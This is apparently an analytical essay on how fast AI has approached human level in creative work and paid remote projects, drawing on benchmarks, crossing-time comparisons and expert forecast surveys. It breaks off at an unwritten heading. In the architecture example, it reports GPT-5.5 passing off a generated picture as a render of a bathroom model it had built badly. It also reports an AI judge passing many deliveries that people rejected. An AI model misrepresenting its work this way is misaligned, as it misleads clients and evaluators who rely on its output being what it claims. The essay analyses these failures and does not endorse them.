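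The latest scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which gives 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1. The last three are within eight projects of each other, so their order means little. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), scored far higher, even though it wasn't running at its highest effort setting. Hinchcliffe (2026) points out in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that these scores don't mean AI could take over 41.3 percent of jobs, because the projects are a limited selection of one kind of work.

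### Why the early work was rejected

Mazeika and colleagues reviewed about 400 evaluations of 2025 agents and sorted the problems into four groups. One delivery can fall into several groups.

| Problem | Share of deliveries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of simple shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file, or one in the wrong format |
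| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

Many of these are mistakes that no professional would make, such as delivering a video that lasts a sixtieth of the agreed time. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to the agents' inability to check their own work, particularly in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the result from several angles or trying it out.

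The few successes were mostly in creative fields. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joined voice-overs to intro and outro music. They also produced acceptable logos, advertisements, written reports and interactive charts. Nearly all of these deliverables were a single picture, recording or piece of text, or a short program, so the agents did best on the projects that most resemble bounded tasks. Each field had about ten projects on average, and no agent succeeded on more than six in total, so a separate success rate for each field would have meant very little at the time.

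### What changed by July 2026

Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were newer than the models in the first test and also ran in a much better setup. The original agents could spend at most $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a new setup with a full desktop computer and more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work and Audacity for sound. Agents could work for up to 24 hours and use a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one.

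The testers also added a second AI agent as a critic, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares everything with the brief, as a demanding client would. It sends faulty work back to the first agent for revision until it accepts the result or the money runs out.

The budget was $50 per project for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but $150 for Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety says it set both limits high enough for most projects to finish. It also says Fable 5 costs more per unit of text it processes, so three times the budget doesn't mean three times the work. Still, it is hard to know how much of the gap between Fable 5's 15.8 percent and Opus 4.8's 8.3 percent is due to the budget, or how well Opus 4.6 would have done with the new tools and a critic.

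The comparison between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 is probably cleaner, since both scores appear in the same table. Anthropic cut the price by a fifth between the two versions, so the same budget buys 25 percent more text. That could explain a small improvement, but hardly the rise from 43 accepted projects to 99.

The budget also matters to a client who tries an AI first to save money and hires a freelancer only if it fails. At the average price of $633, a 15.8 percent chance of not needing the freelancer is worth about $100, less than Fable 5's $150 spending limit. A 41.3 percent chance is worth about $261. But these figures assume that AI succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. The six projects that Manus completed in 2025 averaged only $287 in value, and at that price even a 41.3 percent chance is worth $119. Many attempts will cost less than the limit, but the client also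 has to spend time checking the result.

The automation rate counts unfinished work as a failure even if a freelancer could quickly fix it, so AI may already be useful on many of the projects it fails. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. This is consistent with people still being paid to work with AI.

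### A faked render and a generous judge

In one of the architecture projects, the client wants a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. The client supplies a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. An architect would normally build a 3D model of the room and have software calculate a picture from it, called a render, so that it shows the real proportions.

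GPT-5.5 built a misshapen 3D model without surface textures. It then used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted that as the render, but the picture doesn't show the room that GPT-5.5 modelled. A client who ordered tiles and a bath based on the picture might find that they don't fit.

This can happen when a system that makes convincing pictures is given a job in which the picture is supposed to be evidence of something else. Nobody could catch the problem from the image alone, but the evaluators could because they also had the 3D model.

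The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge that opens the files in the proper programs and decides whether a client would accept the work. The center adjusted the judge until its average score for four earlier systems matched the human figure of 3.3 percent, then used it to evaluate two new models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
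| GPT-5.5 | 15 projects (6.3%) | 43 projects (17.9%) |
| Opus 4.8 | 20 projects (8.3%) | 45 projects (18.8%) |

The judge passed 2.9 times as many GPT-5.5 deliveries as people accepted, and 2.3 times as many from Opus 4.8. People had rejected at least 28 of the 43 GPT-5.5 deliveries it passed. It still ranked the systems in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress between human evaluations. The Center for AI Safety notes that OpenAI found a similar but much smaller problem with the automatic grader for GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks.

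The Center for AI Safety attributes this to checking that requires computer skills agents lack. A judge that can't operate a 3D program properly won't notice that the model of the bathroom is misshapen. The critic may have made matters worse. If the new models revised their work until an AI critic approved it, the remaining faults would be ones that an AI tends to miss. A judge adjusted on the cruder mistakes of older systems would then score their work too highly, even if it had been accurate before. The grader for the GenEval image benchmark also became less accurate as models improved, but it erred in the opposite direction, by rejecting good pictures.

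### Are longer projects harder for AI?

If a project has 20 dependent steps and an agent gets each one right with probability p, the chance of a sound delivery is p²⁰, which is 36 percent when p is 0.95. To succeed 90 percent of the time, the agent needs a p of about 0.995, or one error in 200 steps.

Assuming 20 steps, the formula converts the published success rates of 2.5, 15.8 and 41.3 percent into errors on about 17, 9 and 4 percent of steps. The error rate roughly halved between October 2025 and July 2026, and again by November. Assuming 10 or 50 steps changes the error rates but barely changes the ratios between them. One more halving would bring the success rate to about 65 percent.

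On this view, progress could have been fairly steady even though it looked like a standstill followed by a leap. The first results were already weak evidence of this. When Mazeika and colleagues had people compare different agents' work, newer models generally did better than older ones, although nearly all of the work was still unacceptable.

In the simplest version of this model, the number of steps is proportional to the hours a professional needs, so doubling a project's length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes 16 percent of 11.5-hour projects should complete 40 percent of projects half as long, but only 2.5 percent of projects twice as long.

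That prediction fails badly. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took the professionals and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. When fitted to the spread of human times in the index and to Fable 5's overall score, the model behind the prediction implies that fewer than one of Fable 5's 38 successes would come from the longer half of the projects. A flat success rate means that about 19 did.

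The main reason is probably that human hours are a poor measure of how many steps an AI needs. A detailed digital painting may take an illustrator ten hours, but an image model makes one in a single step. A skilled person can quickly transcribe a piece of music or try out a fast-moving game, but the Center for AI Safety lists both among the things current models can't do. A short project with one impossible step is harder for an agent than a long project with none. Similarly, in Alexander's bet, DALL-E 3's many correct pictures of the cat couldn't make up for the prompts it never got right.

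Agents can also repair their mistakes, and the simple formula leaves this out. If the critic notices a share c of the bad steps and the agent gets one more try at each, the reliability of a step rises from p to

p + (1 − p) × c × p

If p is 95 percent and the critic detects half the errors, this comes to 97.4 percent, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36 to 59 percent. If the critic detects 80 percent of the errors, the chance rises to 79 percent. Even a mediocre critic can therefore help a lot, provided it detects the errors that matter to the client.

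Length may still matter among projects of the same kind. Suppose illustrations usually take people 30 hours and AI completes a third of them, while music transcriptions take 3 hours and AI completes none. Longer projects would then look easier for AI overall, even if a 40-hour illustration were harder for it than a 20-hour one. The Center for AI Safety pooled many kinds of work, so its finding can't rule this out.

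A test with more uniform tasks supports that idea. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 office and computer tasks, half of which take a skilled person more than about 1.6 hours. Its creators found that "performance drops sharply as tasks grow longer", as quoted by Clark in *Import AI 464*. The best agent completed 20.6 percent of the tasks, or 54.8 percent with partial credit. Longer tasks of this kind mostly have more items to track and more chances to lose one, so the time a person needs is a reasonable guide to the number of steps.

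The time a project takes a human is therefore a poor predictor of which creative projects AI will manage next. More useful predictors would be whether the project requires something no current model can do, and whether the agent can detect its own mistakes.

### Bad design or bad file handling?

The low early scores could mean that making good pictures is only a small part of a designer's job. They could also mean that AI could already design well enough but couldn't operate the software or save the files properly. Which explanation is right matters for the image record, because under the second, AI already had the design skill and scored low only because it lacked a different one.

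There is good evidence for the second explanation. More than a third of the 2025 deliveries were incomplete, and more than a sixth had corrupt or unusable files. The agents were also poor at using a mouse and a screen. GPT-5 completed four projects through typed commands but only two when it had to operate the computer as a person does. Even the childlike drawings may be partly due to trouble with tools. Scale Labs had given the agents access to GPT-Image-1, whose artworks and photographs people rated highly in the ImagenWorld tests. An agent that delivers a figure made of circles and rectangles either didn't use the image model or couldn't turn its output into the kind of file the client wanted.

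But file handling can't be the whole explanation. Poor quality affected 45.6 percent of the deliveries, so at most 54.4 percent would have passed even without any other problems. By July 2026 Fable 5 had professional software, a critic and plenty of time, and it still failed 202 of the projects. Its ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the small claws that hold the stone had a lazy, rounded design. The Center for AI Safety showed the ring, the tree-care advertisement and the bathroom as examples of Fable 5's deliveries, and thought no client would accept any of them as finished.

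Anthropic's November table also includes a score for how well each model operates a computer, which allows a rough comparison of the two explanations.

| Model | Computer use (OSWorld 2.1, partial credit) | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | 20.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 17.9% |
| Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | 21.3% |
| Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | 41.3% |

The two columns don't rise together, as they should if operating software were the main obstacle. Opus 5.5 is almost as good with a computer as Fable 5.2 but completes only half as many projects. GPT-6 Astra is clearly worse with a computer than Opus 5.5 but completes about as many projects. Four models aren't much evidence, and OSWorld tests ordinary programs more than 3D modelling or video editing. Still, by late 2026 something other than basic computer skills seems to separate the best model from the rest.

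Judgment is a plausible candidate. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, so someone still has to find and fix the rest. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than on those that called for judgment. When Fable 5.1 was asked to design a graphic, it had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but crammed in so much information that the point was hard to see, while a staff designer made a clean, simple chart.

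In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer models didn't meet Epoch's standard for employees either. But Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try and Epoch had begun to automate it.

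## How long other skills took, and how forecasts of creative milestones fared

AI took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any human at chess, but only three to go from untrained to trained human level at recognising what is in a photograph. AI Impacts worked out both figures in 2020, along with similar ones for draughts, Go and StarCraft, a computer war game played in real time. Forecasters can use these figures to judge whether image generation was unusually fast only if they cover similar ranges of skill, and most don't.

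| Skill | First system | Beginner level | Top human level | Years from first system | Years from beginner level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1951 | About 1956, or 1961 at the latest | 1994 | 43 | 33–38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | 49 |
| Go | 1968 | 1987 or earlier | 2017 | 49 | At least 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 1998 | 2018 (high professional level only) | About 20 | About 20 |
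| Recognising photographs (ImageNet) | 1998 or earlier | 2012 | 2015 | At least 17 | 3 |

### Where the clocks start and stop

The early dates are often guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) counts from about 1956, when Arthur Samuel showed a draughts program on television. Part of the evidence that the program played at beginner level is that IBM's share price reportedly rose when shareholders saw it. The paper counts to 1994, when a program called Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and took the title after he withdrew because he had cancer.

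Chess has a better measure, the Elo rating, which is based on a player's results. A player with rating A should score

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

per game on average against a player with rating B, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) ends the crossing in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902 and the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. By the formula, Rybka would have scored 57 percent against him. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that it was the stronger player overall. Stopping the clock there would give 40 years instead of 49. The start is less certain, because it comes from a graph without sources that puts a 1957 program at about 800, a typical beginner's rating.

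*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses a list of ratings that begins much later. In that list, the best program of 1984 had a rating of 1631, already above the average player's rating of about 1500. A program passed human level by 2005, but those 21 years leave out the earlier progress. In rating points, chess programs had covered 40 percent of the distance from a beginner to Kasparov by 1984. The first 40 percent took 27 years and the other 60 percent took 22, so progress was nearly twice as fast in the second period.

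*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses that programs were better than beginners by 1987. The end point is more certain, because DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a new version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the one that had beaten him. Counting from 2015, when AlphaGo first beat a professional, would give about two years, but DragonGod's definition rules that out.

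The StarCraft figure is the weakest of the five. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, bases the start date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, who thought a program could have beaten a new player as soon as the game came out in 1998. The end date is December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional known as MaNa. They played the game's sequel, and MaNa seems to have finished that year's circuit in 13th place, so the figure spans two different games and stops before the top of the human range.

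ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its annual contest, a program could guess five categories for each picture and was marked right if one of them was correct. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (AI Impacts, 2020) put the bottom of the human range at 81 percent, the median score of five volunteers who tried the task for the study. AlexNet, the neural network that won the contest in 2012, scored 84.7 percent. The top of the human range was 94.9 percent, scored by one person who had practised on a few hundred pictures. A network beat that in 2015 with 95.5 percent.

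The starting date is uncertain because it rests on only five volunteers. The weakest scored 74 percent and the best program of 2010 scored 71.8, so the crossing could have begun as early as 2011. Counting from the best volunteer's score of 89 percent would make the crossing shorter than three years. The end point may also be too early. Hardly anyone practises labelling photographs, whereas many people devote their lives to chess, so a talented person with years of training might have stayed ahead of the programs for longer.

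AlexNet was both the first program to beat the typical volunteer and the first modern program in the contest, so counts from those two milestones start at the same date. Counting from 1998, when researchers built an early image-recognising network, LeNet, gives 17 years, most of which passed before programs reached human level.

Even a narrow range of human performance can take years to cross. Programs that look for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs started just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. Data on more skills are hard to find. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes an attempt to measure other crossing times that was largely abandoned for practical reasons. For some tasks, researchers had compared programs only with experts.

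### The same clock for pictures

For pictures, the crossing time depends on whether the range measures how good they look or how closely they follow the prompt.

One way to define the human range is by appearance, from what an untrained adult can paint to work that the general public can't reliably tell from a professional's. DALL-E 2 was clearly past the bottom of that range in 2022, and earlier systems may have been too. By 2024 image generators were close to the top, since ordinary viewers in both the Chicago study and Alexander's test correctly judged whether an image was made by AI or a person only about 60 percent of the time. Crossing this range therefore took about two years, or a little more if it began before DALL-E 2. Counting from the blurry computer-generated faces of 2014 gives ten years, and counting from the first programs that drew by fixed rules would give decades.

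Two years for image generation is close to the ImageNet figure, and both figures rely on lenient end points. For ImageNet, the best human result came from a single annotator, and for image generation, the judges were members of the public. Professional artists in the Chicago study were still right 75 percent of the time, so by their standard image generation had not fully passed human level in 2024.

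Chess would have taken much less time if judged by a standard as lenient as the one used for pictures. A casual spectator probably couldn't have told the moves of the best program of 1984 from a strong human's, which would cut the time chess took from 49 years to 27 or fewer. That's still far longer than the two years pictures took, so measurement explains only part of the difference.

If the human range measures accuracy, it runs from what an untrained person can draw correctly, however crudely, to what a careful illustrator can do with plenty of time. Almost any adult could draw a recognisable picture of an astronaut holding a fox in lipstick. By this definition, in the 33 months between DALL-E 2's failure on Alexander's five prompts and the release of GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, models only reached the bottom of the human range rather than crossing it.

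In that case, image generation had been crossing from below to above human level for about 21 months by December 2026, and judging by the GenOlympiad scores, it probably hadn't finished. The crossing is therefore either one of the fastest on record or one that began only recently, depending on how a forecaster defines it.

### Fourteen months in mathematics

Progress has also been fast on tasks where a near miss isn't good enough. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems. When that tier came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. QbitAI, a Chinese technology site, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026.

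The 14 months on FrontierMath cover only the upper part of the human range or what lies beyond it, so they aren't a crossing time. Most people would score zero, so a model that scored 5 percent was already far above the bottom of the range. But progress was much faster than on paid creative work over nearly the same period. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are a fair way to compare percentages that start low and end high. On FrontierMath the odds rose from 1 to 19 to about 41 to 1, a factor of roughly 770. On the Remote Labor Index they rose by a factor of 27 between October 2025 and November 2026, as the automation rate went from 2.5 to 41.3 percent. The FrontierMath factor is imprecise because it depends on the few problems that GPT-6 Astra missed, and the revision of the test may also have contributed to the rise.

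Small errors matter more in mathematics than in illustration, since one false step can ruin a proof but a viewer may overlook a sixth finger. Even so, FrontierMath was not among the last tests on which AI models did well, which suggests that strictness is not the main obstacle. A computer can check a final answer, and often a whole proof, quickly and with little computation, but no program can check in the same way whether a novel is good. A company can therefore have a model attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times and train it on the attempts that work, with nobody reading the failures.

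### What AI researchers expected

The best record of past expectations comes from surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports forecasts from 296 researchers surveyed in 2019. Another survey took place in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest, which had 2,778 respondents in late 2023.

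Three of the milestones are creative. Each date in the table is the year by which the respondents as a group saw a 50 percent chance that AI would reach the milestone.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2019 survey | 2023 survey | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist | 2027 | – | 2028 or earlier | Probably feasible |
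| A song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | Earlier than in 2016 | After 2027, but by 2033 | Undecided |
| A novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2049 | 2034 | 2033 or earlier | Undecided |

The text of the 2023 survey doesn't give an exact date for the Top 40 song, but other details narrow it down. Grace and colleagues list the six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years, and neither the hit song nor the bestseller is among them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), a later journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and finds that only three had moved earlier. Those three must be the bestseller and two mathematics tasks, so the forecast for the Top 40 song must have moved later.

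These dates are uncertain, partly because only 27 people answered the question about the bestseller in 2016. The dates also depend on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's probabilities and averaged the curves, which gave 2049. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the numbers that define the curves, which gave 2059 from the same answers. The form of the question matters too. In 2023, half of the respondents named the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and the others gave the probability for a given year. For AI that outperforms people at every task, the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's implied 34.

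### Setting the dates against events

In most of the surveys, respondents predicted when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to, which can't be observed directly. For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues instead asked when someone would achieve each milestone and make it public. Although that is a harder standard, the predicted date for the bestseller was still much earlier.

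The first song milestone has probably been feasible since about 2025, judging by the random pairs in the Brazilian experiment. A stricter test would mix AI songs with unreleased ones by a star and play them to people who know that star's work well. If the AI songs passed, the forecasts of 2027 and 2028 would have been slightly too late.

Whether AI has met the Top 40 milestone is more debatable because of the survey's wording. The survey question required a system that can "output the complete song as an audio file", which Suno does every day. The song only had to be good enough to reach the chart, and a song that good may still never chart, since most songs need promotion and a known name. "Rubberz" reached only number 58 in the US, and "The Adult I Dreamed Of" was a South Korean hit with human lyrics. The milestone is therefore still unmet if it requires an actual US hit made entirely by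 AI, but someone who cares about quality could reasonably say it has been met.

It's harder to tell whether AI has written a bestseller. The Japanese web novel only won a fantasy contest, and it's unclear whether AI wrote any of Thélyson Orélien's bestseller. Sales also depend heavily on the author's fame, and publishers have dropped a book over suspected AI use. An AI-written book could be good enough without appearing on a bestseller list, or could already have appeared there under a human name. The 2049 forecast now looks much too late, but the forecasts of 2033 and 2034, which were made later, are still plausible.

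Forecasts changed a lot when researchers saw what language models could do, and seem to have followed progress more than anticipated it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models may explain the change between 2016 and 2019. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and among respondents who had to name a year, the expected wait for an AI-written bestseller fell by about six years. Grace and colleagues found smaller drops for the two song milestones, of two to three years, which could be due to chance.

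A more recent panel considered a higher standard for novels, that they be worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. According to *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the average expert estimated that 23 percent of the panel would, in 2030, choose a "rapid" scenario in which AI writes such novels as the closest match to reality. The report originally described this figure as the chance of the scenario happening, and the Forecasting Research Institute later corrected the wording. The scenario also includes new cures for cancer and AI that outcompetes every software engineer, so the figure is weak evidence of what the experts expected for novels alone.

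### Were the forecasts too early or too late?

A list of only the milestones that AI has reached will make forecasters look too cautious. At the end of 2026, for example, we can know that a forecast of 2027 was too late, if the event has already happened, but we can't yet know that it was too early.

Zhang and colleagues show how large this effect can be. The probabilities that researchers gave in the 2016 survey add up to an expected 3.9 milestones by the start of 2022. AI had reached two, so progress was, if anything, slower than they had forecast, though with so few events the difference could easily be chance. Judged only by the two milestones that AI had reached, however, the researchers would seem to have badly underestimated it. AI beat top poker players about two years before the median forecast date, and it beat the human benchmark on a set of Atari games more than 13 years before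 the median date.

The song forecasts look quite good by the same method. The 2016 respondents gave each of the two song milestones slightly less than even odds of being feasible by the end of 2026, so they expected about one of the two by now. One probably is feasible, and it is debatable whether the other is.

Their worst mistakes were in mathematics. In 2023, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that OpenAI had published a solution to one of them in September 2026, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The survey specified a solution without further human help, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes how independently OpenAI arrived at the method. Even so, the forecast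 was more than 20 years too late. The researchers had also expected AI to produce a hit song and a bestselling novel long before such a proof, but the proof came while people could still dispute whether AI had done either.

None of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey involved drawing or painting a picture, although DALL-E 2 and Midjourney had been out for more than a year. The closest task was turning a short video of a place into a realistic video from a different angle. The nearest thing to a scored forecast for pictures is therefore the betting on Alexander's five prompts, where forecasters expected him to win about a year before he did.

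## What the cases share, where they differ, and what the image record predicts

AI has come closest to human level on creative work that someone can judge in a few minutes or less. The table compares the cases and adds mathematics, which had few of the advantages of pictures. The entries for training data are rough because the leading companies rarely publish what they train on.

| Case | Measure passed | When | Measure not passed | Length of the work | Cost of judging one piece | Tolerance of small errors | Training data |
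|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Near parity for the general public | 2024 | Every detail of a demanding prompt | One image | About 7 seconds | High for looks, none for exact prompts | Vast, much of it with captions |
| Poems | Parity for general readers | 2024 | Approval by critics (untested) | Under a page | A minute or two | High | Large |
| Songs | Parity on random pairs | 2025 | Parity on similar songs with lyrics | 2–4 minutes | A few minutes | High, except in the voice | Over a million songs even in 2020 |
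| Video clips | Near parity on selected silent clips | 2025 | Realistic physics | Up to 30 seconds | A minute or so, with replays | High on a first viewing | Vast, but with few clear views of one object acting on another |
| Passages of prose | Experts prefer a fine-tuned model to trained writers | 2025 | The same without fine-tuning | Up to 450 words | About 2 minutes | Low among experts | Vast |
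| Novels and feature films | A Japanese fantasy contest | 2025 | Critical success, or a fair blind test | 100,000 words or 2 hours | 2–7 hours | Moderate | Far fewer works |
| Paid projects | 41% accepted | November 2026 | Most projects accepted | 11.5 hours of human work (median) | Three people opening files in the right programs | Low | Few complete records |
| Research mathematics | 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier | September 2026 | None on this test | A short answer after long reasoning | Almost nothing, by computer | None | Limited, but a computer can check new attempts |

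Among the creative cases, the order of events fits fairly well with how long each kind of work takes to judge. AI neared parity first on pictures and poems, then on songs, clips and pages of prose, and hasn't clearly done so on whole novels, films or most paid projects. But the works that take longest to judge are also the longest and have the fewest examples to train on, so we can't tell from eight rows which of these matters. The dates also mark different achievements, since fooling a stranger with a picture for seven seconds is a much easier test than producing a bathroom design that a client would pay for.

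People draw at least four conclusions from records like this: that other skills will follow images, that images are a special case, that AI hasn't passed the best humans, and that no skill has a single curve.

### Will other skills follow images?

The first reason to expect this is that people forecast badly from what AI can do at the time. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reprints a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table contained nothing about generating images, programming or mathematics, so a forecaster who expected only better versions of the systems in it would have missed all three. An influential 2013 paper on jobs by Frey and Osborne had assumed that computers would be limited to tasks whose procedures a programmer could write down, but neural networks soon learned many tasks whose procedures nobody could write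 down.

Alexander's bet and Marcus's horse riding an astronaut both fit this pattern. Such examples prove little by themselves, because people remember the failures that AI overcame. A list that someone drew up beforehand is better evidence, and Davis's prompts come close to that. Of the 11 that ChatGPT failed in November 2024, GPT-4o could do seven by the following July. If that rate continued, half of the remaining failures would disappear every five and a half months.

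Models probably overcome the easy weaknesses first, however, and make little progress on some others. Video models, for example, have improved much more at following prompts than at depicting forces, momentum and energy.

A forecast in late 2024 that all other creative skills would follow image generation to human level within two years would have been fairly accurate. Songs, short clips and passages of prose all reached or neared parity with human work by some measure in 2025. The forecast would have been too early for feature films and most paid projects.

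Paid projects are the strongest evidence against using image generation as a template for other creative skills, because so many of them consist of making pictures. GPT-4o could draw all five of Alexander's prompts in March 2025, but fifteen months later the best agent still failed 96 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

People who expect other skills to follow images can point to the best score on the index, which rose from 2.5 to 4.2 percent between October 2025 and June 2026, then to 41.3 percent five months later. At the earlier pace, reaching 100 percent would have taken another 38 years from June. Erdil had warned against this kind of extrapolation in March 2025, before the index existed. He wrote that the systems of the time would do very poorly on any good test of remote work, and that a straight line through their scores might put success decades away, a conclusion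 he called clearly unreasonable.

He advises extrapolating only for tasks that AI can already do with minimal competence. For the rest, he would reason from how difficult the task is, how much training data exists and how hard it is to tell a model whether it succeeded. So the image record is a good reason not to dismiss a skill because AI is bad at it now, but it's a much weaker guide to when AI will become good at it, which depends on those other factors.

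### Are images a special case?

Pictures are unusually cheap to judge, they can contain small errors that nobody notices, and a person can throw away the bad ones. A short calculation shows how much this helps. If a model produces an acceptable piece with probability p, and judging one piece takes time c, then finding a good one takes on average

c / p

of someone's time. At seven seconds a picture, a person with eight hours to spare can expect to find a good one even if the model succeeds only once in 4,000 tries. A 100,000-word novel takes 6.7 hours to read, so the model would have to succeed 83 percent of the time. Editors give up on bad manuscripts early, which narrows the difference, but a novel that falls apart in its last third will still use up most of a day.

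The same arithmetic applies when companies collect ratings for training. AI judges would make ratings cheap, but they can be biased towards AI work. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of 718 short stories on a five-point scale. People gave the human and GPT-4 stories almost the same average rating, while an AI judge rated the GPT-4 stories 0.83 points higher.

Mathematics is the strongest counterexample to the claim that images are special. A single error makes a solution wrong, and users can't just pick the most attractive of several flawed outputs as they can with images, yet AI nearly solved FrontierMath's hardest tier in 14 months.

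Someone who thinks images are special can answer that mathematics shares images' most important advantage, which is that results are easy to check. Erdil similarly argues that clear success criteria make it easier to improve a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

This is a good answer, but it gives up much of the original claim, because images become one of many tasks where feedback is easy to get, and tolerance of errors matters much less than it seemed to. Even the narrower claim doesn't easily explain paid projects, which are hard to judge but on which AI improved quickly. Perhaps many parts of a project are easy to check even though the whole isn't. A program can confirm that a file opens or that a video lasts eight minutes, and agents often failed on such things in 2025. If that explains the progress, the remaining failures should mostly be in quality.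 The testers could check this by repeating their 2025 count of what was wrong with each delivery.

Erdil has another explanation for the order in which AI acquires skills. He expects it to catch up first where it has much more data than a person and where evolution hasn't made human brains especially efficient, so scientific reasoning should come before seeing and moving. Mathematics fits this well. Painting arguably does too, since our ancestors didn't need it to survive. Knowing how bodies and falling objects move is a much older skill, and image and video models are still bad at it.

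### Has AI passed the best people?

None of the blind tests compared AI pictures with pictures made by leading illustrators to a brief and with plenty of time. Professional artists could still identify most of the works correctly, and the only measured preference for AI art was slight. The parity results are therefore consistent with AI still being well short of the top of the human range.

Variety is probably the best argument for this. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* that image models often give very similar results, even though their quality has improved. They had people judge, for example, how much the colour varies when a model draws a set of apples.

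Language models have the same problem. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) asked 55 models to list ten nouns as unrelated to each other as possible. GPT-5.4 got the highest score, but 39 of its 40 answers included the word "quasar". Someone who saw only one of those answers would think it inventive.

Beaty and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between AI models and the highest-scoring people. They gave 201 people and 80 models five tasks, such as finding unusual uses for an object and writing a short story, and used software to score the answers for novelty and variety. The best person beat the best model. But that result depends on one person's score, and the highest score in a large group is always partly due to luck. If everyone were equally talented and scores differed only by chance, the best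 of 201 people would still score about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. The comparison also predates Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

Mathematics again provides the clearest counterexample. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had produced a computer-checked proof solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model had helped with other long-standing problems before its release. Among the creative cases, the fine-tuned GPT-4o comes closest, but it competed with other imitators of famous authors, not the authors themselves.

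A proof is either right or wrong, but nothing similar settles who is the better painter. A sceptic could use that difference to dismiss any evidence, so it would be fairer to name a test in advance. For example, a model and ten leading illustrators could each produce one finished picture for each of the same 20 briefs. Art directors would then choose between the model's picture and each illustrator's without knowing who made which. If they chose the model's picture in at least 57 percent of the 200 comparisons, luck would be an unlikely explanation. They could also compare whole sets of 20 pictures, which would show whether the model keeps repeating itself.

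### One curve or several?

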